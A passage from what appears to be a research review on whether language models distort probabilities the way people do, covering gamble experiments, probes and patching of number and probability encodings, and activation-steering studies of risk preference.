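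If r is the share of red boxes and the player has no bias towards a colour, the fitted model sets the probability of red to

r^α / (r^α + (1 − r)^α)

This multiplies the log-odds by α, so an α above 1 makes likely events seem more likely and unlikely events less likely. The average α was between 4.3 and 5.0 for the language models and 2.9 for people. Li and colleagues conclude that language models distort probabilities more than people do, in the opposite direction to inverse-S weighting.

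However, the formula gives both the probability that the player acts on when staking points and the chance that the player guesses red. Suppose an agent knows that red has a 60% chance and therefore guesses red every time, which is the best policy. With α = 1, the formula predicts that it will guess red in only 60% of rounds. Increasing α to 5 raises the prediction to 88%, which is still too low. The fitting procedure capped α at 5, and the language models picked the likelier colour nearly every time, so their estimates clustered near that limit. A perfectly calibrated agent's estimate would also be near the limit. People got a lower α at least partly because they picked the less likely colour more often.

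The stakes provide a check on this. The same fitted model assumes roughly logarithmic utility, under which an agent that believes it has an 88% chance of winning should stake about three quarters of its points. GPT-4o generally staked less than half despite its α of 4.98, so it doesn't seem to have acted on a belief of 88%. The stakes of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 don't show whether they distort probabilities, because both models staked around 90% whatever the ratio of boxes. An agent that maximises expected points should stake the maximum of 95% whenever the odds favour its guess, whether it sees a 60% chance as 60% or as 88%.

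### Gambles at a single probability

The newest models in this literature have been tested only on 50:50 gambles. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5. The models rated how good or bad it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12, and chose between sure amounts and 50:50 gambles over the same range. The study simulated 30 participants per model in each condition.

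When the gambles came one at a time, five of the nine language models took the gamble in at least 94% of trials where its expected value was higher than the sure option's, and in at most 10% of trials where it was lower. When the expected values were equal, most models preferred the sure option. Fitted loss aversion ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, where 1 means that losses and gains count equally. Prospect-theory models gave the best fit to the choices of eight of the nine language models.

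That good fit is not evidence of probability weighting. Because every gamble was 50:50, the choices can show at most the weight of an even chance, and that estimate depends on what the researcher assumes about utility. An agent that values money linearly but gives an even chance the human weight of 0.42 will price a 50% chance of £10 at £4.20. A researcher who assumed linear weighting would instead infer a utility exponent of 0.80 from that price. Similarly, if the agent weighted an even chance of losing more heavily than an even chance of winning, the researcher would infer loss aversion.

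### Whether prospect theory emerges in language models

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) argues that prospect theory applies to language models. He gave five models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, scenarios with three options of equal expected value, such as a sure half point, a 50% chance of one point and a 25% chance of two points. Each scenario had one version about gains and another about avoiding losses. In three of the four geopolitical scenarios, the models as a group took more risk to avoid losses, as prospect theory predicts.

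The effect was strongest in a scenario about a championship game, where the models chose the riskiest option in 0.8% of cases when the game was tied and 85.6% when their team was 15 points behind. The effect reversed in a scenario about changing careers, where the models chose the safe option in 42% of cases for gains and 87% for losses. In a scenario about a business merger, choices differed little between gains and losses.

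Payne's experiment was about framing, and he didn't fit a weighting function. The design would also make one hard to find. Under prospect theory with the 1992 parameters for gains, the sure half point has a value of 0.54 and the 25% chance of two points has a value of 0.53. These values are nearly equal, yet the models treated the two options very differently in the tied game.

The scenarios also change more than the reference point. A guaranteed half point doesn't help a coach who is 15 points down with two minutes left. In one explanation, GPT-4o rejected the safe strategy because it was unlikely to change the result. That choice is sensible when the goal isn't linear in points, and it requires neither loss aversion nor distorted probabilities.

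The framing effect disappeared when Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the same options in mathematical notation. Both models' answers treated the options as equivalent every time, and forcing them to choose didn't bring the effect back. Payne concludes that the bias lies in the language of the scenarios. The contrast is slightly weaker evidence for this than it seems, because o3's answers to the mathematical version used a linear value function, which makes the options equal in value.

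Wang and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the parameters of prospect theory are unstable descriptions of language models' behavior. They used 35 pairs of lotteries from an established economics experiment and sampled each pair 256 times. Two-prize lotteries with varied payoffs are better suited to separating utility from weighting than the other designs, although the lack of a free noise parameter reduces that advantage.

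Wang and colleagues found values of g from 0.58 for Mistral-7B to 3.65 for Qwen2.5-7B. Two models that reasoned before answering, under instructions not to calculate expected values, also differed widely, with a g of 0.81 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.89 for GPT-5-Mini. Both fits were reliable by the researchers' criteria. A g of 2.89 gives a 10% chance a weight of about 0.001, an even chance 0.21 and a 90% chance 0.82. All three are underweighted, whereas a reversed human curve would overweight high probabilities. If the estimate is right, GPT-5-Mini is pessimistic about gambles in general. The estimate may also reflect the missing noise parameter, or how the model responded to the instruction not to calculate.

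On probability weighting, the evidence favours Wang and colleagues. Payne's results show that language models can reproduce human reactions to stories about winning and losing, but the results also reverse between scenarios with the same probabilities. A fixed weighting function would have to assign the same weight to a 25% chance in a merger and in a championship. If a language model has such a function, other influences on its choices are large enough to hide it in these experiments. This doesn't rule out a stable distortion in some models. None of these studies ran a common-consequence test on a current model with new amounts and several wordings and checked whether the same weights explain all the results.

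### Eliciting probabilities and actions together

Asking a model for its probability estimate as well as its choice can show whether it misjudged the probability or gave it the wrong weight, which the choice alone can't. Suppose a model sees a list of 20 outcomes, two of which are $100 wins, and values the next draw at $19. If it estimates the chance of winning at 19%, that would suggest a wrong belief, while an estimate of 10% would suggest an error made after estimating the probability.

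A list of outcomes works better for this test than a stated probability. When the prompt gives a "10% chance", the model can copy the number into its answer, which doesn't show how it represents the probability when choosing. With a list, it has to work out the frequency. The histories in the experiment by Ge and colleagues would work well because they led conversational models to depart from expected value and no one knows whether those models misjudged the frequencies.

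Wang and colleagues came close to a joint test, using verbal probabilities. They had each model choose between a chance of a prize stated as a percentage and a chance of the same prize described by one of 14 expressions, such as "likely" or "doubtful", and found the percentage at which the model chose each option equally often. Utility cancels out because both options offer the same prize. The weighting function w also cancels out if it always increases, because two probabilities with equal weights must then be equal. The percentage is therefore the probability that the model attaches to the expression, undistorted by utility or weighting. The models largely agreed on the order of the expressions, but less on the exact percentages.

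These expressions then replaced the numbers in the original lotteries. If a model treated "likely" the same as its matching percentage, its fitted parameters should have stayed the same. Instead, g rose for most models, and loss aversion also shifted. This seems to show that the weight changed while the belief stayed constant.

The match between words and numbers was only approximate, though. The probabilities of a lottery's two outcomes must add up to 100%, but the values for a pair of expressions usually don't. If a model treats "likely" as 80% and "somewhat unlikely" as 30%, the analysis rescales them to 73% and 27%. The model isn't given the rescaled numbers and may choose based on the originals. Some of the change in g could come from this mismatch.

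Payne's data include another kind of joint evidence, because his prompts asked for a rationale with every decision. In the military scenarios, o3 calculated the expected values correctly around 85% of the time, but its choices still shifted between gains and losses in two of the three scenarios in English. In two cases, it worked out that all three options were worth half a point, then chose the moderate risk in one and the safe option in the other. Its beliefs about the odds were right both times. The shift doesn't require a distorted probability weight either, because the options were tied and the model chose between them on other grounds, such as deterrence and the danger of escalation.

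A model may also report one value and act on another. Marks and Vollberg found this for payoffs. When their models rated one outcome at a time, the ratings rose steeply for small amounts and levelled off for larger ones, with exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. When two of the models rated all the outcomes in one prompt, the ratings became almost linear. A choice model based on the ratings did not reliably predict the choices better than one based on money. Stated probabilities could be just as weakly related to choices, so a correct "10%" is only weak evidence that the model uses 10% when it chooses. A researcher can get stronger evidence by checking whether errors in the stated probabilities and the choices are correlated. If a model overestimates the frequency in some lists and overpays for only the corresponding gambles, both answers probably draw on the same estimate.

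### Models that calculate in writing

A model that writes "0.33 × 100 = 33" and "0.34 × 96 = 32.64" before choosing only has to pick the larger product, so its choices look linear in probability no matter how it represents 33% internally. The reasoning models' preference for expected value is therefore consistent with an accurate internal representation of probability, a distorted one, or no representation that affects the choice.

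The experiments differ in whether the model could calculate before choosing. Li and colleagues had models give their reasoning before their choice. Wang and colleagues disabled reasoning in the open models they tested. Ge and colleagues told models in one condition to reply only with "A" or "B", but a reasoning model can still work through the problem before it replies.

In their other conditions, Ge and colleagues asked for a choice and an explanation. A one-sentence explanation moved most of the conversational models closer to expected value, and a mathematical one often moved them less. If a model gives the letter first, its explanation comes too late to affect the choice. Ge and colleagues didn't separate explaining before choosing from explaining afterwards, so it's unclear how much calculation contributed to either result.

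Written reasoning also complicates tests on activations. After a model has written that a gamble is worth $10, its choice may depend on that text rather than on the "10%" in the prompt. Patching the representation of 20% into the prompt's activations might then change nothing, even if the same representation drives the model's choices when it answers immediately. Immediate answers are therefore a better place to look for the representation first, because the network has to combine probability and payoff internally.

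A researcher can test how much the written calculation matters by editing it. Suppose the model writes that a 10% chance of $100 is worth $10, and so accepts a sure $15 instead. If changing the $10 to $19 makes it reject the $15, its choice follows the text. If the choice stays the same, the model is relying on something other than its calculation, and the researcher then has to explain the price it would put on the gamble without written reasoning. An inverse-S curve that appears only in immediate answers would suggest a distortion inside the network that written arithmetic bypasses, but the distortion could still be in the internal code for probability, the readout or the weighting step.

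## How language models encode numbers and stated probabilities

The closest match between a language model's activations and the human weighting curve comes from Arithmetic-GPT, a very small transformer with 10 million parameters. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) describe it in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*. They trained it only on arithmetic, with no data on human choices, yet its activations for probabilities fit an inverse-S curve.

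### A model trained on expected values

Each of the million training examples was an equation such as 30 × 0.79 − 261 × 0.83 = −192.93. Calculating the left-hand side takes the same steps as calculating a gamble's expected value. In the main version of the dataset, the researchers drew the probabilities from a U-shaped distribution that matches how often English phrases describe each level of probability. About 30% of the probabilities were below 0.1 and another 30% were above 0.9. In a second version, all probabilities were equally common, and two further versions had corrupted answers.

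After training, the researchers recorded the model's 320 final-layer activations for probabilities from 0 to 1. They used multidimensional scaling to place the probabilities on a line and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman's formula fitted these positions best with g = 0.58, close to the 0.61 that Tversky and Kahneman had found for people. With g = 0.58, the formula maps 10% to 0.19 and 90% to 0.68. The payoffs' positions resembled prospect theory's value function, with exponents of 0.42 for gains and 0.45 for losses, and loss aversion of 1.4.

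The positions also jump in places, so Zhu, Yan and Griffiths warn that the smooth functions from human research may not describe them well. An appendix shows the same plots for the other versions and for LLaMA-3-70B, a general-purpose language model. These all look less human-like, but the paper gives no fitted g for them, so the size of the difference is unclear.

Efficient coding predicts the direction of the effect, since the model spreads out the probabilities that appeared most often in training. A code that spaced probabilities exactly by that frequency would put 10% at 0.30.

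### A curved code with an accurate readout

Whether this code is distorted depends on how the model decodes it, which can be tested with arithmetic. If the model treated 0.10 as 0.19, it would answer 0.10 × 100 with about 19. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths tested it on 20,000 new arithmetic problems with uniformly distributed probabilities and payoffs. The model trained on the U-shaped distribution assigned an average probability of 0.94 to the correct answer (to two decimal places), compared with 0.98 on problems that resembled its training data. The uniformly trained model, whose activations looked less human-like, did worse on both tests (0.83 and 0.93).

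An agent that stores probabilities as log-odds would produce a similar inverse-S curve even if it decoded them exactly. Log-odds run from −4.6 to 4.6 for probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. Rescaling that range to run from 0 to 1 puts a probability of 0.1 at 0.26 and a probability of 0.9 at 0.74.

With g = 0.58, the fitted formula also puts an even chance at 0.41, below the middle of the line. The training data give no reason to expect this asymmetry, because their distribution is symmetrical, with 10% as common as 90%. A one-parameter fit can't show whether the asymmetry is in the model's encoding or comes from the formula.

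The choice of layer raises another doubt. In a transformer, calculations at later tokens can use what earlier layers computed for a probability, but the final layer's output is used only to predict the next token. If the researchers recorded that output at the probability's own position, the model never uses the plotted activations when it multiplies the probability by a payoff, and the plot would show only a by-product of the code it does use.

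### Predicting human choices from the activations

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths fitted a regression to people's choices between gambles, using Arithmetic-GPT's activations for the expected value of each option and for the difference between them (960 numbers). The model made no choices itself. On about 13,000 problems, the regression explained 70.8% of the variance, compared with 51.5% for prospect theory and 31.6% for the difference in expected value. Those figures are for the data used in fitting, and the table shows how well regressions of this kind predicted problems left out of the fit.

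| Source of the activations | Variance explained in held-out choices |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, trained mostly on extreme probabilities | 57.7% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, all probabilities equally common | 56.7% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, trained mostly on intermediate probabilities | 56.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, extreme probabilities but corrupted answers | 38.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT before training | 33.1% |
| LLaMA-3-70B, reading the gambles as text | 54.0% |

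Changing the distribution of probabilities lowered the regression's performance by about one percentage point, while corrupting the answers lowered it by 19. Learning to calculate therefore mattered far more than the U-shaped distribution that produced the human-like curve. Little of the information the regression uses from the activations seems to depend on that curve.

The comparison with prospect theory is also less one-sided than the first figures suggest. The paper's version of prospect theory weights each outcome separately, without rank dependence. On a smaller data set, the regression explained 51.7% of held-out choices, while prospect theory explained 54.2% of the choices it was fitted to. Because prospect theory has so few parameters, it should do almost as well on new data.

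A regression on LLaMA-3-70B's activations for the written gambles explained 66.2% of the variance in the human choices it was fitted to, while the model's own choice probabilities explained 14.2%. The activations contained information that predicts human choices, but the model chose differently, so a regression on activations can't show how the model itself uses that information.

### The dispute over number codes

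Most evidence about larger models concerns numbers in general, and researchers disagree about how models encode them. A linear code spaces 10, 20 and 30 equally, while a logarithmic code does the same for 10, 100 and 1,000. A digit code stores each digit separately, and a periodic code stores a number's position on several repeating waves. For example, a number's position on a wave that repeats every ten numbers gives its last digit.

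AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, argue that language models encode numbers on a compressed, roughly logarithmic scale. They gave six models numbers near successive powers of ten, found the direction in which the activations varied most, and measured how fast the gaps between powers of ten grew along that direction. Each gap would be ten times the previous one in a linear code and the same size in a logarithmic one. The growth factor was between 0.54 and 1.33, so the spacing was roughly logarithmic or more compressed.

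However, the result depended on the method. With the direction that best predicted the number itself, the factor rose to 2.6 for Llama-2-7B and about 15 for Mistral-7B. Random letter strings of the same lengths as the numbers also produced an ordered, compressed line in some models, so part of the pattern may reflect the length of the text rather than the size of the number.

The case for a linear code rests largely on Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. They trained linear probes on addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits, and more flexible probes did no better. But the probes predicted the logarithm of each number, because the numbers covered too wide a range. A logarithmic code would allow the same linear readout, so this result doesn't contradict evidence for a logarithmic code. The probes were also imprecise. At every layer, fewer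 than half of their predictions were within 1% of the true number.

Patching experiments suggest that Mistral-7B does exact addition digit by digit, without using a number's overall magnitude. Zhu, Dai and Sui ran the model on 5678 + 1234 and replaced the activations at one digit of 5678 with those from 9999. Patching the second digit gave 7212, the correct answer to 5978 + 1234. Each patch changed the sum as if only that digit had been replaced, even though probes at later digits could recover the value of all the digits so far. Probes could also recover the number from the words that followed it, but patching those words had almost no effect.

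This fits Levy and Geva (2025), who, according to Cacioli, found a separate circular code for each digit, with 9 next to 0. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), probes built from waves recovered numbers accurately across the layers of six models, which is evidence for periodic codes. But *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that the raw frequencies of numbers in training text already have the same periodic pattern. Only some of the systems with that pattern also cleanly encoded remainders, such as the last digit.

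These codes can coexist because a vector of 4,096 activations can hold a logarithmic magnitude in one direction and digits in others. The researcher's method determines which one stands out. The code that matters for a gamble is the one the model uses when it chooses.

### Logarithmic geometry and what models do with it

Cacioli tried to settle the dispute by measuring geometry, behaviour and causal effects in the same models. He compared distances between activations for integers from 1 to 1,000, durations from a second to a year, and lengths from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. The main analysis covered the last 16 layers of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. A logarithmic pattern fitted better than a linear one in all 96 combinations of model, quantity and layer. In Llama's best layers, the distances between integer activations correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with the logarithmic prediction and 0.51 to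 0.69 with the linear one. The number of digits also affected the distances, but much less than magnitude did.

Efficient coding could again explain this, since small integers are much more common than large ones in the web text he analysed. He didn't vary the training data, so the link is a correlation. The Arithmetic-GPT experiment did, which makes it valuable even though the model is small.

The models' behaviour did not consistently follow this geometry. With a logarithmic code, two quantities should be easier to tell apart when their ratio is larger. Cacioli asked the models to compare expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the larger quantity was 1.05 times the smaller to 89% when it was three times as large. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference. For durations and lengths, both models performed at chance, although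 their geometry was just as logarithmic.

Those two failures may come from the mix of units in the stimuli, which included both seconds and minutes, and both metres and kilometres. Activations were less similar for equal quantities in different units than for different quantities in the same unit. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit if this happened, but didn't.

Mistral scored 50% when comparing ordinary numerals, favouring one position, and he also concludes from this that it can't use its number code for comparisons. But both models scored above 97% on the numeral comparisons in his causal experiment, so the failure depends at least partly on the prompt.

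In the causal test, shifting Llama's activations along the magnitude direction had a clearly larger effect than a random shift at layer 5, where the geometry was weaker, though the effect was only 2.8 percentage points. At layer 23, where the geometry was clearest, the effect was barely larger than that of a random shift. The size of this drop is uncertain because the paper gives the late-layer effect as 0.001 in a table and 0.011 in the text. The layers differed less in Mistral, where a shift along the magnitude direction had 2.9 times the effect of a random one at an early layer and 2.3 times at a late one. Cacioli notes that later layers might use magnitude in a way that a shift along one straight line can't detect.

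### Magnitudes that probes recover better than models do

A model can also fail to use magnitude information that a probe can read from its activations. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time, while a linear classifier trained on their activations was right 93% to 99% of the time. In Mistral-7B, another probe estimated single numbers with a typical error of 2.3% in these artificial prompts and 19% in scientific papers.

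The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on the task, while each model saw one worked example. Two models almost always named the second number, apparently imitating that example. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models averaged 92%, and adding the classifier's error to the training objective raised this to 95%. The second gain suggests that better internal comparisons can improve answers, but Yuchi and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations while the models answered.

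### From numbers to probabilities

Even a well-established logarithmic code for numbers would not explain inverse-S weighting. A logarithmic scale compresses large probabilities, so the step from 1% to 2% is 0.69 while the step from 98% to 99% is only 0.01. To produce an inverse-S curve, a code must be precise at both ends of the scale. A log-odds code meets this requirement, since both steps are 0.70. People also treat 99% and 100% as very different, which a logarithmic code would not explain.

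If a prompt states the chances of both winning and losing, a model could compute the log-odds of winning by subtracting one logarithmic code from the other. Given "a 90% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of nothing", the natural logarithm of 90 minus that of 10 is about 2.2. Researchers could test whether models do this by omitting the chance of losing from the prompt. If a model depends on that number, its code for high probabilities should become less precise, and the prices it gives for gambles with a high chance of winning might change too.

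Format is another complication, because a prompt can state the same probability as 5%, 0.05 or "1 in 20". These are easy to relate in a logarithmic code, where turning 5 into 0.05 subtracts a constant and turning 20 into 1/20 reverses the sign, but they have little in common in a digit code. When Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary numerals and tested it on scientific notation, it explained 56% of the variance. A probe trained on scientific notation and tested on ordinary numerals explained only 34%. A probe trained on both explained more than 99%, so a good fit on mixed formats doesn't show that the model uses one code for all of them. Their scientific notation also had only positive exponents, so it included no numbers below 1, and Cacioli's geometry tests used whole numbers.

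One of Cacioli's behavioural tasks resembles valuing a gamble. He asked models which was larger, for example "47% of 89" or "38% of 112", and told them not to calculate exactly. Llama was right 58% of the time and Mistral 69%. If the percentage were the chance of winning and the other number were the prize, each product would be an expected value, so errors in combining the two numbers could be mistaken for probability weighting.

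### Words for probabilities

Probabilities can also appear as words, which have no exact correct value. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to rate 11 such expressions from 0 to 100 and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. As a group, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People tend to split on this word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50.

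Models gave higher numbers than people did to both negative words, such as "unlikely", and positive words, such as "likely". An inverse-S pattern relative to people would raise the numbers for low-probability words and lower them for high-probability words. The gap between models and people was about two points larger for negative words, but the evidence for this difference was borderline. The models' numbers for opposites also came closer to adding up to 100, with "likely" and "unlikely" summing to about 96 for models and 85 for people.

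A second test checked whether each model used the words consistently. The model received a number, named a matching word, and then, in a separate prompt, gave a number for that word. On average, the final number differed from the first by 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The difference was about 27 points for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, worse than if they had always answered 50. Researchers often study activations in small open models like these, so an inconsistent encoding of probability in one of them may be weak evidence about larger models.

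The probability a model assigns to a word such as "likely" may also depend on the statement it describes. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and colleagues in which models assigned the same expression a higher probability when the statement agreed with the models' prior beliefs. In a gamble, the model's internal representation of "likely" might therefore combine the probability the speaker meant with the model's own belief about the event.

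### Explicit answers and implicit probabilities

A model can answer a question about a probability correctly and then generate text that conflicts with its answer. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) call the first explicit reasoning and the second implicit reasoning in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*. They gave ten open models multiple-choice questions about dice, coins and medical statistics. They then turned the same situations into unfinished text and measured the probability the models assigned to each possible next word.

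In one example, the prompt gave Llama-3.3-70B the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff inside and outside surgical wards, and said that 18% of staff worked in surgical wards. A staff member named Sam had about a 15% chance of burnout and about an 11% chance of anxiety. When asked for the probability of anxiety, the model assigned 99.96% probability to the correct option. But when completing a sentence about Sam's most likely condition, it assigned 99% to anxiety, even though burnout was more likely.

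Probability weighting is an unlikely cause. Anxiety is more common than burnout in surgical wards (13% against 8%) and less common elsewhere (10% against 16%). Given those rates, the model would have to treat the 18% as more than 54% to conclude that anxiety is more common overall. The human weighting function turns 18% into about 25%. The correct explicit answer isn't strong evidence that the model calculated accurately, because 11% was the only option between the two rates for anxiety.

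The results for dice are also evidence against a distorted encoding of probability. When a prompt described one roll of a fair die, Llama-3.3-70B spread its next-token probabilities almost evenly over the six faces. When the prompt mentioned the result of an earlier roll, the model became biased towards or against repeating that number. A distorted encoding of one sixth would affect every face equally, so it can't explain a bias that depends on the earlier roll. Next-token probabilities reflect patterns in text as well as any estimate of the odds, so they are a poor substitute for measuring how the model encodes probability.

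In *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026) asked models for the probability of each possible answer to a question before and after giving them evidence. On a logarithmic scale, the new probabilities were roughly proportional to the sum of the old ones and the evidence, with an average R² of about 0.76. If the constant of proportionality is 0.5 and the evidence favours neither of two answers, the log-odds are halved, so a 90% probability becomes 75%. But the constant varied with the prompt, and Farmer and colleagues treat the probabilities as outputs, not as measurements of the model's internal states.

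### The nearest measurements in large models

No published study appears to measure how a large language model encodes stated probabilities and then test how the model itself decodes them. The Arithmetic-GPT paper is a partial exception because it plots LLaMA-3-70B's activations, but it doesn't fit a curve to them or test the decoding. When LLaMA-3-70B had to do expected-value calculations directly, it got the whole-number part right in only 21% to 39% of cases, so its answers couldn't provide the clean check that Arithmetic-GPT's did.

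*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested ordinary language models on sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, processes that move between unseen states and produce a symbol at each step. After the language models had read at least 15,000 tokens of a sequence, linear probes could recover the probability of each hidden state from their activations. The probes fit better than controls, including probes that used only next-token predictions, in cases where hidden-state probabilities and next-token predictions should differ in theory. A high linear fit doesn't rule out mild distortion. These probabilities are also beliefs that the model inferred from the sequence, and it may encode a stated "10%" differently.

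Activations also contain information about token probabilities. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), a regression on activations recovered the log-probability of a string of text with moderate accuracy. This log-probability measures how expected the wording is, so it could be high or low for a prompt that mentions a 10% chance of winning.

In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu and Yan (2025) looked for a model's beliefs about events in its activations. They trained a separate network to compress the activations into a few variables, with the constraint that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. The recovered probabilities were close to the true values and more coherent than the ones the model reported. The constraint partly guarantees this coherence, but it doesn't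 guarantee accuracy, so the activations must have contained accurate information about probability. Because the researchers trained the network that extracted this information, the result doesn't show that the model itself uses it.

*Representation Engineering* (2023) used an older method to find a direction for probability. It took 50 pairs of descriptions in which one event was more likely than the other, and extracted the direction that separated them. Such a direction can rank events by probability, but it can't show whether the model represents 10% and 20% as too close together. The paper extracted directions for risk and monetary value in the same way.

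## Whether internal signals of risk and value drive language models' choices

Researchers can find directions for probability, risk and monetary value in a model's activations, and can test whether the model uses them when it chooses by steering along them. Most such experiments have steered risk-taking as a whole, so the change in behavior could arise at any step from encoding the probability to applying the choice rule. None of them changes only the model's representation of a stated probability.

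### Probes for utility and preference

*Utility Engineering* fitted utilities to language models' choices between pairs of outcomes, some of which were lotteries. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Because the utilities are fitted to the model's own choices, they already reflect any nonlinear valuation of money, which therefore wouldn't cause a departure from this average. Nonlinear probability weighting would. If a model gave an even chance the human weight of 0.42, the utility of a 50:50 lottery would fall below the midpoint of its two outcomes' utilities by 8% of the difference between them. The result suggests that larger models distort probabilities less, although they could still overweight very small chances even if the average gap is small.

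The study's linear probes show that utility can be decoded from activations, but they don't test whether it drives choices. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* adds a causal test. Its probes predicted which of two tasks Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B would pick, and steering Gemma along the probe's direction changed its picks. A probe trained on the ordinary assistant persona also predicted and steered the choices of other personas, including an evil one with roughly opposite preferences.

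This result links a signal of value to choice, but the options were tasks, not gambles, so they had no probabilities to distort. If the same signal drives choices between gambles, it probably reflects each gamble's overall value, after the model has combined probability with payoff.

### Steering risk preferences in Gemma-2-9B

Zhu and colleagues built a steering vector from the preference map they had elicited from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They showed the model gambles with possible payoffs of $0, $50 and $100, asked it to say in one word how appealing each was, and recorded its activations. They then fitted a sparse linear regression to predict from the activations how strongly the model had favoured each gamble, and scaled the regression coefficients to unit length to get the vector.

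Zhu and colleagues compared it with a vector fitted to the model's stated certainty equivalents, and with the difference between activations for words such as "danger" and "gamble" and words such as "safety" and "guarantee". The test used four choices: an 80% chance of $4,000 or a sure $3,000, a 5% chance of $100 or a sure $5, and the same two choices with losses. They added each vector at every token, multiplied by up to 900 in either direction.

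Both vectors fitted to the model's behaviour shifted its choices as intended, and both worked best at layer 39, near the output. The word vector had little effect even at its best layer, 41. All three had the same length, so the effect evidently depends on a vector's direction as well as its length, though random vectors would have been a stricter control.

The measure of success averaged the shift over gains and losses, so a change in probability weighting alone is unlikely to explain the result. If the vector raised the weight on every stated probability, gambles on gains would become more attractive and gambles on losses less attractive, and these effects would tend to cancel in the average. A shift towards gambling in both cases looks more like a general willingness to take risks.

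Label bias could also explain the result. The example prompt lists the gamble as option A, and the researchers measured the choice from the probabilities of "A" and "B", so the vector may have favoured the letter "A" rather than the gamble.

The same vectors also changed the model's risk ratings for 150 real-world behaviours, such as bungee jumping or betting on horses. With positive steering at the final layer, the model described stealing a cable connection as slightly less serious than some other kinds of theft. Since the direction also changes moral judgements, it represents much more than probability.

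Zhu and colleagues found that neither expected utility nor cumulative prospect theory matched the model's preference map. They judged this by eye and tried only one set of parameters for prospect theory, so others might fit better. But without a fitted utility or weighting function, the vector's effect can't be expressed as a change in either one. The vector's direction also depended on the method used to derive it. The vectors derived from the map and from certainty equivalents, both meant to capture risk preference, had a correlation of −0.63 at layer 1 and 0.64 at layer 41.

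The study therefore provides a readout and an intervention that changes choices. To separate probability from payoff, it would also have needed to vary the payoffs when constructing the vectors and to remeasure u and w under steering.

### Checking for an effect on the answer format

*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) shows how to check whether a steering vector acts on a model's answer rather than its decision. The study steered a language model's choices between options involving pain and pleasure. At layer 15, a direction from pain to pleasure modestly shifted the model's preference between two answers, while a direction aligned with the answer tokens shifted it much more.

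*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the part of its incentive vector that matched the answer letters. In games with two possible actions, the remaining vector still shifted the choices of two Qwen models. The effect was weak, and strongest in games where the incentive alone identified the preferred action. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. A study of gambles could use the same procedure to measure how much of a risk vector's effect comes from the answer format.

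### A risk axis that also changes patience

In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen identified a single direction that ordered several language models' lottery choices from risk averse to risk seeking. They found it by training a sparse linear probe on prompts that elicited the two kinds of response. Small shifts along this direction changed the models' risk-taking as intended, but also changed how they valued delayed payments.

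Steering a model towards risk seeking lowered its implied discount rate, making it more willing to wait for a larger sum, and steering it towards risk aversion did the opposite. According to Leng and Nguyen, risk aversion and patience go together in people, which is the reverse of the pattern in the models. The same steering had only a weak effect on how much money a model kept for itself when dividing a sum, and this effect varied by model.

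A direction that changed only the weight on stated probabilities shouldn't affect a choice between $100 today and $120 next month. It might if the model treated the later payment as uncertain, but a general willingness to give up an immediate, guaranteed sum would explain both results just as well. Leng and Nguyen's abstract gives the sign of these effects but not their size. They would also need to separate probability from payoff to identify a probability code.

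Researchers can also build a vector for patience directly. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026), such a vector affected choices at every layer tested, most strongly at layer 44, while a control intervention had a much smaller effect. Comparing this vector with a risk axis in the same model would help show whether both studies found the same signal.

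It is also unclear whether a single risk direction covers all gambles. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) compared activations across three gambling tasks and found that the directions for reading out risk were far from parallel. In LLaMA, any two tasks shared only 5.5% to 14% of the 200 features that best predicted one measure of betting. A direction extracted from one kind of prompt could therefore miss the signal the model uses in another.

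### Steering an even chance

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of making Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct take more risk. One method prompted the model to act as a risk-taker. Another amplified a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A third steered the model along the direction of a probe trained on examples of risk-taking.

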